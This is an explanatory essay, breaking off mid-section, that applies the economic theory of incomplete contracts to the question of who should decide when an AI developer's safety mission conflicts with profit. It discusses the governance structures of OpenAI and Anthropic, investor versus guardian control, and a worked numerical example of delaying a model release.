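# Who Decides When an AI Developer's Safety Mission Meets Unforeseen Costs

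## What an AI developer's founding documents leave undecided

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems began with a promise to put safety or the public good before profit. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a profit-making arm in 2019. Since October 2025 it has run its business through a for-profit company, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints that company's board. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has been a for-profit company since it started in 2021, but a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company has the right to elect most of its board. Both companies wrote their promises into charters, certificates and policies. No such document can cover every situation, and economists study who should decide the situations it leaves out in the theory of incomplete contracts.

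This kind of gap appears, for example, when a developer has promised customers a new model this quarter and reserved the computing capacity to run it, and its safety team then asks for three more months of testing. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines much the same case and asks who could insist on the delay over the chief executive's objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the registration statement that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, puts the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin at 11%, which gives an adjusted operating profit of a little over $1.8 billion. A delay that cost the company a tenth of that revenue, or about $1.7 billion, would eliminate about nine-tenths of the profit if expenses stayed the same.

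The company's stated purpose does not settle whether to accept such a loss. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". The safety team would point to the word "responsible". The sales team could answer that effective safety research depends on building the most advanced models and that commercial success helps to pay for them, as Anthropic itself argued in 2023 when it introduced its trustees. The clause does not specify how much revenue a given reduction in risk is worth. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly" (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026).

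### Why agreements have gaps

An incomplete contract does not say what each party must do in every situation that may arise. Hart (2017) recalls in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that until the 1980s formal economic theory dealt with complete contracts, in which the parties provide for everything that can happen. Real contracts are vague and leave out important things. In his example, a power plant arranges to buy pure coal from the mine next door for many years. Coal has many possible impurities, and the parties cannot easily list them all in advance. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract may well allow the mine to deliver high-ash coal.

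Economists use the word "contract" broadly here. *Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 1999) applies the idea to government departments, whose mandates are as loose as an AI developer's mission. The US State Department's mandate is "promoting the long-range security and well-being of the United States", which doesn't specify the events that might call for one policy or another.

Tirole lists three reasons economists usually give for such gaps. One is that the parties cannot foresee every event. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) quotes OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation, which declared the organisation's property "irrevocably dedicated" to research on safe AI and ruled out private gain. By 2019 the work cost more than the organisation could raise as a nonprofit. Another reason is that terms are costly to write, even for events that everyone can foresee. A rule on delayed launches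 would have to allow for combinations of the kind of danger, the strength of the evidence, the length of the delay, what rivals had already released and how much cash the developer had.

The remaining reason is that some terms are hard to enforce, since a court can apply a term only if it can verify the facts. A judge can find out whether a board voted or engineers ran a test, but it is much harder to establish whether a model was safe enough to release or whether another month of testing would have found anything.

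Tirole doubts that the first of these reasons explains as much as economists think it does. Their models assume that the parties choose a contract rationally, which requires them to know at least what they stand to gain or lose, even if they cannot describe the events that will cause it. People who know that much can sometimes agree on a procedure instead of a description. In his example, a research unit and its customer cannot say in advance what the invention will be, but they can agree that the researchers will name a technique later and that the customer will then either pay a fixed price or go without. The arrangement works as long as neither side can renegotiate. If they can, and the price is more than half of what the invention is worth, the customer can refuse to buy, act as though the research had produced nothing useful, and bargain the price down to half the invention's value.

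This objection has some force against AI developers. OpenAI's founders did foresee that profit and mission might conflict, though they could not describe how. Sam Altman, one of the founders, said in a 2017 interview quoted by Latsonas that they never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. But Tirole's procedure requires both parties to take part and to know what the invention is worth. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on the general public, which, as Anthropic noted when it introduced its trustees, does not contract with the company. People may also never learn whether a delay prevented an accident.

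Some gaps are deliberate. Contracts often omit events that the parties could easily foresee and describe, as Hart and Halonen-Akatwijuka (2024) note in *More is Less*. A clause about one event reduces disputes if that event occurs, but its terms become a reference point that can make bargaining harder in every other event. A safety promise that names a price would probably have this effect. If a developer promised to delay any dangerous launch unless the delay cost more than $1 billion, managers could cite the figure in disputes it was not meant to settle, and the safety team would have to argue that each smaller delay was worth the money.

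### The right to fill the gaps

If an agreement has gaps, somebody has to fill them. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, the 1986 paper by Grossman and Hart that began this line of work, distinguishes two kinds of contractual right. Specific rights are those the contract lists. Residual control rights are the rights to decide whatever the contract and the law leave open. The paper defines ownership as the purchase of these residual rights. If a coal contract does not specify which coal to dig, for example, the owner of the mine may choose.

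An investor with a veto over mergers can block one, and may be able to trade consent for something else, but the veto gives no power to order or forbid a model's launch. Anthropic's trustees have a weaker right, to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Notice gives them time to object, but whether an objection has any effect depends on their other powers.

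Control is also separate from income. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, treats the two as distinct design choices, with the company's legal form as another. An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, but Anthropic's share classes separate them almost completely, so knowing who would profit from an early launch reveals little about who could stop it. Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, earn the same returns as ordinary Class A shares but have no vote unless the law requires one. The trustees' Class T stock elects a majority of the directors and earns nothing. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company that the co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and also earns nothing.

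### Stockholders, directors and managers

Most large American companies, including Anthropic, are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts the board of directors in charge. The board chooses and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. They also vote on a few large matters, such as mergers and changes to the certificate of incorporation, but not on when to release a product. The board therefore holds the residual right to decide on a launch. It usually leaves that decision to managers but can take it back.

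Stockholders still have strong indirect influence over directors. Only they can elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic explained in its 2023 announcement, and companies often pay directors in stock. In Anthropic's view, all the main ways corporate law holds directors accountable push them towards the stockholders' financial interests. In a typical startup, according to Weiss, the founders, the investors or both together control the company.

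A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial returns, the interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both PBCs. The law does not rank the three interests, and Latsonas notes that the Delaware courts have not yet defined what balancing them requires. To meet the duty, a director's decision need only be informed, free of personal interest and not so unreasonable that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. A board that delayed the launch for three months would almost certainly meet this standard, and a board that went ahead would meet it in most cases.

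Weiss argues that the PBC form adds less than its users suppose. Directors of an ordinary company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly present it as good for the company's long-run value, and courts rarely second-guess them. On this view, the PBC form mainly spares directors from having to make that argument. That could matter when a delay would protect the public but the company would never earn the money back. But the same board still decides, and the same people still elect it. Anthropic made a similar point about its own status. It said the law permits its directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public, which is why it created its trust.

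The public benefit corporation form also doesn't provide an outside measure of success. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company under five headings, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. Anthropic set the standard and assessed itself against it, and the trustees added a closing comment.

### What each document can settle

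A developer's safety promises are scattered over six kinds of document with very different legal force.

| Document | What it covers | Who can change it | Whom it binds | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter or mission statement | Aims and principles | The company's leaders | As a rule, nobody | Yes |
| Certificate of incorporation | Legal purpose, classes of shares and their votes | The board proposes a change and stockholders vote on it | The company, its directors and its stockholders | Yes, on request to the state |
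| Bylaws and committee rules | How the board works and what its committees oversee | Board or stockholders for bylaws; the board for committee rules | Directors and officers | Usually, once the company lists its shares |
| Investor rights, voting and stockholders' agreements | Information, board seats and vetoes for named holders | The parties, by whatever majority they agreed | The parties only | Seldom before a listing |
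| Trust agreement | How guardians take office and use their powers | At Anthropic, the trustees with the board or the stockholders, or a very large majority of stockholders alone | The trustees and the company | Anthropic's, since October 2026 |
| Published safety policy | Tests, safeguards and who approves a release | The company | Staff, as an internal rule | Yes |

The boldest language tends to appear in documents with the least legal force. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, says that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a strict legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit, and Latsonas finds it hard to see how one owed to all of humanity could constrain anybody. Lawyers also use "charter" to mean the certificate of incorporation, which is legally binding but can be changed. Willison (2026) compared the versions of Anthropic's certificate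 on file in Delaware and found that the company's purpose in 2021 was "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". A later version introduced the phrase "long term benefit of humanity".

A public document can tell readers little when important terms are in private agreements. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), an early October post on the forum LessWrong, describes an earlier version of Anthropic's certificate that required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or the director elected by the preferred stockholders. The list of those decisions was in an agreement that outsiders could not read. They could not read the trust agreement either, so loops could only presume that it let some large majority of stockholders dissolve the trust.

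Later that month Anthropic published many of these papers with its registration statement. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) counts 33 exhibits, including the certificate and bylaws, an investors' rights agreement, a stockholders' agreement, and the trust and founder agreements. Anthropic blacked out parts of the commercial contracts, including the revenue targets to which Google can tie $30 billion of its funding. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a three-month delay would put that money at risk.

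Of these documents, the safety policy comes closest to naming who would decide on the delayed launch. Sharma reports that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final judgment on whether a risk assessment and the resulting release plan are adequate. If the case for release relies heavily on the argument that the model adds little to the risks other developers already create, the board and the trust must both approve. Sharma still recommends that investors ask how the company would resolve a disagreement among management, the board and the trust. The company can also rewrite the policy. The board can overrule the chief executive, the trustees elect a majority of the board, and a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trustees' powers.

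### Candidates for the last word

Four groups have a serious claim to the final decision. Guardians, such as Anthropic's trustees or the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, hold power over a company to protect its mission, and investors do not choose them. Investors provide the money and bear the loss when a launch is delayed. Founders and staff know the technology best, and the company would struggle to replace them. Public authorities, such as state attorneys general and national regulators, act for people outside the company whom an unsafe model could harm.

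## What incomplete-contract theory says about who should decide

Economists developed the theory of incomplete contracts to explain why one company buys another. In the theory, people first commit money or effort to a joint project, then find a gap in their contract and bargain over how to fill it. Whoever holds the residual control rights bargains from the stronger position. The parties can foresee this, so the allocation of control affects how much each commits at the start.

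### Hold-up

In Hart's coal example, the mine's owner may lawfully keep digging high-ash coal after ash turns out to matter, and can demand a high price for switching. The power plant's owner has little choice but to pay, because coal from any other mine would be expensive to transport. Economists call this hold-up, which means using a gap in a contract to extract better terms from a party that has already invested. The two owners can still reach a deal through renegotiation, which means changing an agreement after something happens that it didn't cover. The harm occurs earlier, when the plant is planned, because an owner who expects hold-up may build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs for as long as the plant runs.

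Buying the mine in advance would remove the threat, because the plant's owner could then order low-ash coal and replace a manager who refused to supply it. But if the manager used to own the mine, she would now need permission to try a better way of running it, and the plant's owner could demand part of the gain in return. The purchase would therefore protect the plant owner's investment but give the manager less reason to invest in finding improvements.

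Hold-up can also stop a project from getting funding. Hart describes a manager who borrows 100 for a project that will yield 120 and promises to repay the 100 at the end. Halfway through, she threatens to leave unless the lender reduces the debt. The project is worth nothing without her, so if the two have equal bargaining power, they split the 120 and the lender recovers only 60. A lender who foresees this will refuse to lend. Investors in a company that depends on a few researchers face a similar risk, which is one reason they ask for votes as well as a share of the profit.

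### The model step by step

Moore's *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986* presents a simplified version of Grossman and Hart's 1986 model, with two managers, two assets and three dates.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The managers sign a contract that settles only who owns which assets. Manager 1 receives the set A₁ and manager 2 the set A₂. |
| ½ | Each manager privately chooses how much to invest, x₁ or x₂. No contract can fix these amounts. |
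| 1 | The managers learn what their contract left open and bargain over it. If they agree, they split the gain from agreement equally. If they fail, each leaves with the assets he or she owns. |

Let *i* stand for either manager. If the two agree at date 1, manager *i*'s side of the business produces uᵢ(xᵢ). If they fail, the manager earns vᵢ(xᵢ | Aᵢ) alone, an amount that depends on the investment and on the assets the manager owns. The gain from agreement is therefore u₁ + u₂ − v₁ − v₂. Each manager chooses the investment that maximises

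vᵢ(xᵢ | Aᵢ) + ½(u₁ + u₂ − v₁ − v₂) − xᵢ

The manager keeps investing until another dollar would bring in exactly a dollar:

½uᵢ′(xᵢ) + ½vᵢ′(xᵢ | Aᵢ) = 1

The prime marks the extra return from one more dollar of investment. The amount that would be best for the two managers together, xᵢ*, satisfies a simpler condition:

uᵢ′(xᵢ*) = 1

Moore assumes that an investment always adds more inside the relationship than outside it, and that the outside return is at least as high when the manager owns more assets. The first assumption makes the left side of the manager's condition smaller than uᵢ′, so both managers invest too little. Ownership affects only the second term. Suppose another dollar of a manager's effort would produce $1.60 if the two managers agree. If they fail to agree, it would produce $1.00 with the asset and $0.20 without it. A manager who owns the asset expects $1.30 (80 cents plus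 50 cents) and invests the dollar, while one who does not own it expects 90 cents (80 cents plus 10 cents) and keeps the dollar.

Two people cannot both have full control of the same asset, so a change of ownership that encourages one manager to invest discourages the other. Control should go to the party whose investment matters more, meaning that the gain from encouraging it exceeds the loss from discouraging the other's. Grossman and Hart add that the answer depends on how much the decisions left open by the contract affect each company. If those decisions hardly affect one company, the other should own both, and if each company is affected mainly by how its own assets are used, the two should stay separate.

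*Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extends the model to larger groups that include employees. It treats ownership as the right to exclude other people from an asset, and illustrates this with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a yacht. The chef can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that is worth 240 to the tycoon and nothing to anyone else. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. An equal three-way split would give the chef 80, less than the 100 he would spend, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can replace the skipper and split the 240 between them. The chef would then get 120, so he learns the cuisine.

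The chef would also receive 120 if he owned the yacht. But Hart and Moore then suppose that the skipper, too, can spend 100 on local knowledge that adds another 240. If either the chef or the skipper owned the yacht, the other would be discouraged from investing. Only the tycoon's ownership encourages both to invest, although the tycoon invests nothing. Hart and Moore find more generally that if only one person has an investment to make, that person should own everything. They also find that a person should own an asset if it adds nothing to other people's efforts without that person.

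At an AI developer, a contract can state how much money an investor will provide, but it cannot specify good ideas or careful work. This favours giving control to the people who supply the ideas, provided that investors still expect to get their money back. The same logic applies to safety staff, who have less reason to spend two years developing tests for dangerous behaviour if the sales team can persuade managers to ignore the results. The general public makes no investment in the company, so it has no claim to control under a model about encouraging investment. For public goods, however, Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak later concluded that control should go to whoever values the good most.

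Moore, who helped build this theory, acknowledges its weaknesses. The predictions depend on how the parties bargain, and David de Meza and Ben Lockwood showed that they can change radically if the managers do not start from their fallback positions and split the gain equally. Moore also thinks that bad decisions made after a gap in the contract appears are a larger problem in practice than low investment beforehand. He prefers another model by Grossman and Hart, from 1987, which has no investment or renegotiation. In it, a buyer and a seller fix the price of an item before they know its value to the buyer or its cost to the seller, and the contract may give one of them the right to decide whether the sale goes ahead.

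Suppose the price is 10. A buyer with control will insist on a sale when the item is worth 12 to him, even if it costs the seller 15 to make. He will also refuse an item worth 8 to him, even if it would cost the seller only 5. If the sale needs both parties' consent, they avoid harmful sales but lose many good ones. Buyer control, seller control and mutual consent can each be the best arrangement, depending on which values and costs are likely. The decision to release an AI model is more like this case than like the choice of where to build a power plant, because someone has to decide and the decision may harm someone else.

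### Safety as quality that no contract can specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses the theory to examine when a government should run a taxpayer-funded service, such as a prison, and when it should hire a contractor. Contracts with private prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care and education in some detail, but are much less specific about the guards' use of force or the quality of the staff. A company can therefore save money by hiring unqualified guards without breaking its contract.

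In their model, a manager puts effort *e* into cutting costs. This saves c(e) and lowers the quality of the service by b(e), measured in money. The government and the manager can both observe the loss of quality, but they cannot prove it to a court. Each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The best level of effort for society takes account of both effects:

c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

A private owner needs nobody's permission to cut costs and keeps the whole saving, so the owner chooses a higher level:

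c′(e) = 1

A manager who works for the government needs approval to make the change and receives only part of its net value:

(λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1

Here λ is the share of the idea's value that the government could not obtain without this manager, and the 2 appears because the manager and the government split that share equally. The employee therefore puts too little effort into cutting costs, and the private owner too much. The private owner also tends to work harder than the employee on ideas that raise quality, because the government must pay for them and the owner gets half the gain. Private provision is generally cheaper, but its quality can be higher or lower.

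For an AI developer, safety is the quality that no contract can specify. A company that shortens its testing by three weeks, or gives its safety team less computing power, may break no agreement with anyone. It keeps the saving, while most of the added risk falls on other people. Guardians can refuse such a saving, as a government can when it owns the prison. The case for taking this decision away from profit-seeking owners is stronger when cutting safety costs can do great harm, and weaker when the owners would have produced valuable ideas had they kept control. Similarly, Hart and his co-authors find the case for private companies weak in maximum-security prisons and more plausible in halfway houses, where violence is a smaller problem.

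Hart says competition can improve the private owner's behaviour because customers respond to poor quality. An AI developer's customers will notice if a model writes bad code, but they have less reason to leave if it is useful to them and dangerous to strangers. Hart also considers making the prison company a nonprofit, but doubts that this would fully solve the problem, since the managers could spend the savings on their own salaries. An AI developer that paid no profits to shareholders would therefore still face some pressure to cut corners.

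Hart and colleagues assume that the savings from a cost cut always exceed the harm it does, which favours private owners. They acknowledge that a real cut, such as failing to train guards, might do more harm than it saves. Skipping three weeks of testing, for example, might save an AI developer $100 million but allow a loss many times as large.

### A worked example

An invented case shows how much the choice of decision-maker can matter. Investors can spend $24 billion on a model that will return $30 billion. Just before release, tests reveal a grave hazard with probability 0.2, a mild one with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing. Releasing the model would cause $25 billion of harm if the hazard is grave and $4 billion if it is mild. A delay prevents the harm and costs the investors $10 billion. If the model causes harm, the investors bear 8% of it, through lawsuits and lost customers,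 and the public bears the rest. Nobody can define "grave" and "mild" in advance in words that a court could apply.

Investors who control the company will always release, because even the grave hazard would cost them only 2, while delaying would cost them 10. The expected harm is 0.2 × 25 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2, which is more than the project's profit of 6, so society as a whole loses 0.2.

Now suppose that guardians have control and always delay when they see a hazard. They see one half the time, so the expected cost of delay is 5 and society's net gain is 1. The best policy would be to delay only for the grave hazard, because a delay costs less than that hazard's harm of 25 but more than the mild hazard's harm of 4. Delays would then cost 2 on average and the mild hazard would do expected harm of 1.2, for a net gain of 2.8.

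| Policy | Investors' expected gain | Public's expected loss | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors decide and always release | 5.5 | 5.7 | −0.2 |
| Guardians decide and delay for any hazard | 1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Delay only for the grave hazard | 3.9 | 1.1 | +2.8 |

Guardians do better than investors here, but only because the grave hazard is fairly likely. If its probability were below 0.12 and everything else stayed the same, investor control would be better for society, because guardians would cause many needless delays to prevent rare disasters.

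The guardians' caution can also prevent the project from starting. If a delay costs 15, investors under guardian control expect to receive 30 − 0.5 × 15, or 22.5. That is less than the 24 they would have to spend, so they do not fund the project. They would refuse at any delay cost above 12. Yet the project would still be worth 1.8 to society if only the grave hazard caused a delay. Strict guardians at one company also offer little protection if investors can take their 24 to a similar developer that they control, in which case society would lose 0.2.

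### Why bargaining does not repair the loss

Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain freely will reach an efficient result whoever holds the legal right, because those who value a decision most will pay for it. The 1986 and 1990 models assume that such bargaining takes place once the gap appears. In the worked example, the public would have to pay the investors to delay the release when the hazard is grave. The release would cost the public 23 and bring the investors 8, after subtracting their share of the harm, so any payment between 8 and 23 would leave both better off.

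But the public is not part of the negotiation. To join it, millions of people would have to learn about an unreleased model, estimate their own risk and agree on how to split the cost, and each would be better off letting the others pay. Guardians can speak for these people, but they don't have $8 billion to offer.

Guardian control produces an inefficient result when the hazard is mild. A release would benefit the investors by about 9.7 and harm the public by about 3.7, a net gain of about 6. The investors would pay for permission, but guardians who are barred from profiting from the company cannot take the money. Anthropic's trustees, for example, hold shares that earn nothing. The release therefore does not happen, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8, which is the full difference between the guardians' result and the best one.

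A good reason to forbid such payments is that guardians who could sell their consent might sell it for the grave hazard too. The investors would offer up to 8 for a release that left the public 23 worse off. If the guardians sold their consent in both cases, the company would behave as if the investors controlled it, and society would be back at −0.2. The investors could instead pay into a fund for the people at risk. Someone would have to identify those people and estimate their losses before any harm occurred, and the guardians would have to be willing to accept money in exchange for risk.

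Other remedies would change what the decision-maker has at stake or when the right to decide passes to someone else. If the investors had to bear more than 40% of the harm, they would delay release if the hazard was grave but not if it was mild. In Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's theory of contingent control, the right to decide passes from one party to another when a stated event occurs. This suggests giving guardians the decision only when the danger is grave. Both approaches need someone who can verify the harm or the danger.

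Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, find a similar problem in a model of AI agents that operate people's online accounts. If the platform may block an agent at will, users and the agent's developer invest too little because they fear hold-up. Giving users the right to choose an agent reduces that fear, but the developer still spends too little on safety because some of the harm falls on the platform and on other people. Zhang and Xu propose a conditional right, under which the platform must admit any agent that meets a verifiable safety standard and may refuse any other. Their simulations illustrate how the rule works but do not estimate its effects on any real platform. The rule depends on a verifiable standard, which the investors and guardians in the worked example lack.

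### Whether unforeseen events really prevent a good contract

All of this assumes that the parties cannot write a better contract. Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenge that assumption in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* and turn Tirole's doubt about unforeseen events into a general result. They argue that people who can forecast their possible payoffs, and how likely each one is, can write a contract that works as well as one that describes every event.

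Such a contract sets up a game for the parties to play after the event. Hart explains one version with the coal mine. Suppose the parties want to reward the mine's manager for reducing her costs, which both can observe but no court can verify. The manager announces her cost. The plant's owner may accept it or challenge it by naming a lower figure. If he challenges it, she pays a large fine to a third party and then receives an offer to supply coal at a price halfway between the two figures.

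If her true cost is 10 and she has announced 16, the offer is 13. She would earn 3 by accepting, and her acceptance proves that she lied. The plant's owner then collects the fine. If her true cost is 16, she refuses to supply at a loss, and the owner pays a fine for a false challenge. Knowing this, she tells the truth and he does not challenge her. The contract can then tie her pay to her true cost, and she has the right incentive to reduce that cost whether or not she owns the mine.

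The result holds very generally if the parties can commit not to renegotiate, and Maskin and Tirole show that it survives renegotiation if the parties are risk-averse. Tirole (1999) argues that a theory of complete contracts may also be able to explain ownership and authority. Maskin and Tirole do not dismiss the older work. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, calls its insights valuable and objects only to some of its theoretical foundations.

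Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model that gives incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. In Hart's later summary, ownership matters again if the parties do not mind risk, cannot use a third party and can always renegotiate after the game has ended. These conditions matter because, without a third party to receive the fine in the coal example, one party's penalty is the other's gain, and parties who can always renegotiate may bargain their way out of what the contract prescribes.

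In his Nobel lecture, Hart admits that he is not comfortable with such strong assumptions. He also notes that, eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole published their paper, he knew of no real contract that used such a game. He does not think judges are the reason, because many are clever and would have learned to enforce the games if they worked. He concludes that people are not fully rational, and in later work with Moore he uses ideas about fairness to explain why parties may prefer rigid terms. Moore concedes that economists still lack a watertight theory of why contracts are incomplete.

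Hart's practical point seems the stronger one, though it shows only that people do not use these contracts, not why. AI developers pose a further difficulty. The game reveals the manager's cost because she will not supply coal at a loss. A similar offer to a developer would reveal only what an unsafe release would cost the developer, which is 8% of the harm in the worked example, and nothing about the other 92%. Guardians could challenge the developer's claims on the public's behalf, but they would need to know the harm themselves, and a fine means little to people with no financial stake in the outcome. Even if Maskin and Tirole are right about two companies that trade with each other, their contract would not protect people who never signed it.

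### What the models assume

These models assume that the bargaining parties have the same information, including what each has invested and what the contract left out. In an AI company, the engineers who ran the tests know far more about a hazard than the trustees or shareholders do, and managers can decide which results to pass on. Because information can be unequal in this way, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, actual influence over the decision.

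In the 1986 and 1990 models, everyone also has enough money to pay for any deal worth making. A founder who wanted to delay a launch could seldom offer $10 billion to investors who objected. A developer that caused a disaster might be unable to pay for it, and its investors normally lose no more than the money they put in. The investors' share of the harm would then fall as the harm grew, which would make them less careful about the worst hazards.

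In incomplete-contract theory, ownership means control over things, such as a mine, a yacht or a list of clients. It gives power over people only because they need those things to do their work. Hart notes that buying the mine would achieve little if nobody could replace its manager, who could demand a huge pay rise for switching to low-ash coal. An AI developer owns its models, but it may rent the computers that run them, and its best researchers can leave. So whoever has the legal right to decide on a launch may depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

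Grossman and Hart treat the relationship as a single event, but developers release new AI models several times a year and may delay one launch to protect their reputation for the next. The economic models also leave little room for outsiders to fill gaps in a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), which compares contracts with the goals engineers set for AI systems, points out that people sometimes leave a gap for a court or another third party to fill later with better information. A founding document could do the same by referring hard cases to an independent body or a regulator, which would then need access to the test results.

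Finally, everyone in the models knows the possible gains and losses and agrees on how likely they are. In the worked example, guardians are the better choice if the chance of a grave hazard is above 12%, and investors are if it is below. The founders of an AI developer have to allocate control years before anyone has built the AI model in question, and they have no record of past disasters from which to estimate that chance. If one founder believes it is 5% and another believes it is 20%, they could both accept the theory and still disagree about who should decide.

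## The case for mission guardians whom investors cannot remove

In the models of Grossman, Hart and Moore, control usually goes to the people whose effort it would encourage most. Guardians look like poor candidates by that test because they neither build nor fund an AI model. Besley and Ghatak's *Government Versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* (2001) changes one assumption by having the project produce a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and which nobody can keep others from enjoying. In this model, the party that values the good most should own the project, even if the other party does all the investing.

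### Why the party that cares most should own a public good

In their example, a government agency can spend 2 to improve a school. The improvement would be worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity that cares about the local children. The charity has money but cannot make the improvement itself, and no contract can specify what counts as an improvement. The improvement ought to happen, since it costs 2 and is worth 6 in total.

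Suppose the government owns the school. Once it has spent the 2, it will finish the work whatever the charity does, because the better school is worth 1 to it. The charity can enjoy its 5 without paying anything. The government foresees that it would spend 2 to gain 1, so it does not invest.

If the charity owns the school, neither side gets anything until they agree, because the work needs the government's continued help. They split the 6 equally. The charity pays the government 2, bringing the government's total to 3. That leaves the government 1 ahead after its costs, so it invests. Ownership helps here because it weakens the owner's bargaining position, whereas in the coal mine example it strengthens it. As owner, the charity has to pay for the government's help, when it could otherwise wait for the benefit.

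In the general version, θg and θn stand for how much the government and the charity value the project, and yg and yn for what each invests. The project yields b if they cooperate. If their talks fail and party *i* is the owner, it yields a smaller amount, Bⁱ. With an equal split, the government receives

½[(θg + θn)b + (θg − θn)Bⁱ] − yg

and the charity receives

½[(θg + θn)b + (θn − θg)Bⁱ] − yn

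Ownership affects only Bⁱ. If the charity cares more, a larger Bⁱ helps the charity and hurts the government. Besley and Ghatak assume that a party's investment adds more to Bⁱ when that party is the owner, because some of the investment's value lies in the investor's own skills. Charity ownership therefore makes the charity's investment worth more after a breakdown and the government's worth less. Both changes encourage investment, but each party still invests less than would be best for the two together.

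Protection from a dangerous AI model is close to a public good in this sense, because a developer that makes its model safer protects strangers as well as customers. If guardians value that protection more than investors do, then under the theoretical model they have a claim to control regardless of what they contribute. But the claim depends on conditions, some of which fit AI developers badly.

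One condition is that the owner cannot easily give the project away later. After the government has invested, the charity would do better to hand over the school and get the full 5 than to keep it and get 3. A government that expects this will not invest. Guardians therefore need a position that is hard for them to give up, as well as hard for others to take.

An AI model also earns private revenue, and Besley and Ghatak find that the investor should own the project if the private part of the return is important enough. They also find that a company that gets nothing from the public good should be the owner if its investment matters sufficiently more than the other party's. AI investors get almost nothing from the public good, but a contract can cover the money they supply, so these exceptions support ownership by researchers more than ownership by investors.

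The two parties may also want different things from the project. A religious charity and a secular government may both value a school but disagree about what it should teach. If the owner decides, the other party has less reason to invest, so ownership by the party that cares most may no longer be best. Engineers who think the guardians are too cautious might likewise put in less effort. Besley and Ghatak also acknowledge that an "overzealous" charity can produce more of a good than society wants. The guardians in the earlier worked example, who delayed the launch even for a mild hazard, resemble such a charity.

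Later papers have tested the bargaining assumptions. Schmitz's *Incomplete Contracts and Optimal Ownership of Public Goods* shows that the result relies on the equal split. Depending on how bargaining power is divided, either party can be the better owner, whatever their valuations. *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods Reconsidered* finds that the result survives one alternative bargaining rule, but *Maintenance Costs, Outside Options and Optimal Ownership of a Public Good* finds that upkeep costs can make the party that cares less the better owner. Besley and Ghatak's argument is therefore best read as a rebuttal of the claim that people who invest nothing should have no control. It cannot show that guardians should prevail at a particular company.

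### Quality that outsiders cannot check

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave a different reason for nonprofit control in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Someone who pays an organisation to send food to a famine abroad cannot see whether the food arrives. The owners of an ordinary company could deliver less and keep the difference. A nonprofit is not allowed to distribute its surplus to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating. Hansmann expected nonprofits to appear where donors or buyers cannot judge what they are paying for.

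Customers cannot see whether a developer ran its safety tests properly or stopped them early, so people who don't profit from an early launch are more credible when they call a model safe.

The argument applies less widely at OpenAI than at a famine charity, because only the Foundation is barred from distributing profits. The company below it has ordinary stockholders, including its own staff. Hansmann's reasoning supports letting the Foundation's directors decide whether to release a model, but it gives the public little reason to trust the information those directors receive from the company's managers.

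### Amoral drift

A company may also start with good intentions and lose them once it has many stockholders. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, explain how this could happen even if most of those stockholders have a conscience. In their model, a company chooses between a clean action and a dirty one, which earns more profit but does damage *d* to outsiders. Each stockholder gives that damage some weight λ, between 0 and 1, but only when he feels responsible for the decision. He votes for the clean action if

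π(clean) > π(dirty) − λd

where π is the company's profit. Suppose the clean action earns 100 and the dirty one earns 120 and does damage of 50. Anyone whose λ is above 0.4 will vote for the clean action. If every stockholder has a λ of 0.6, the vote is unanimous.

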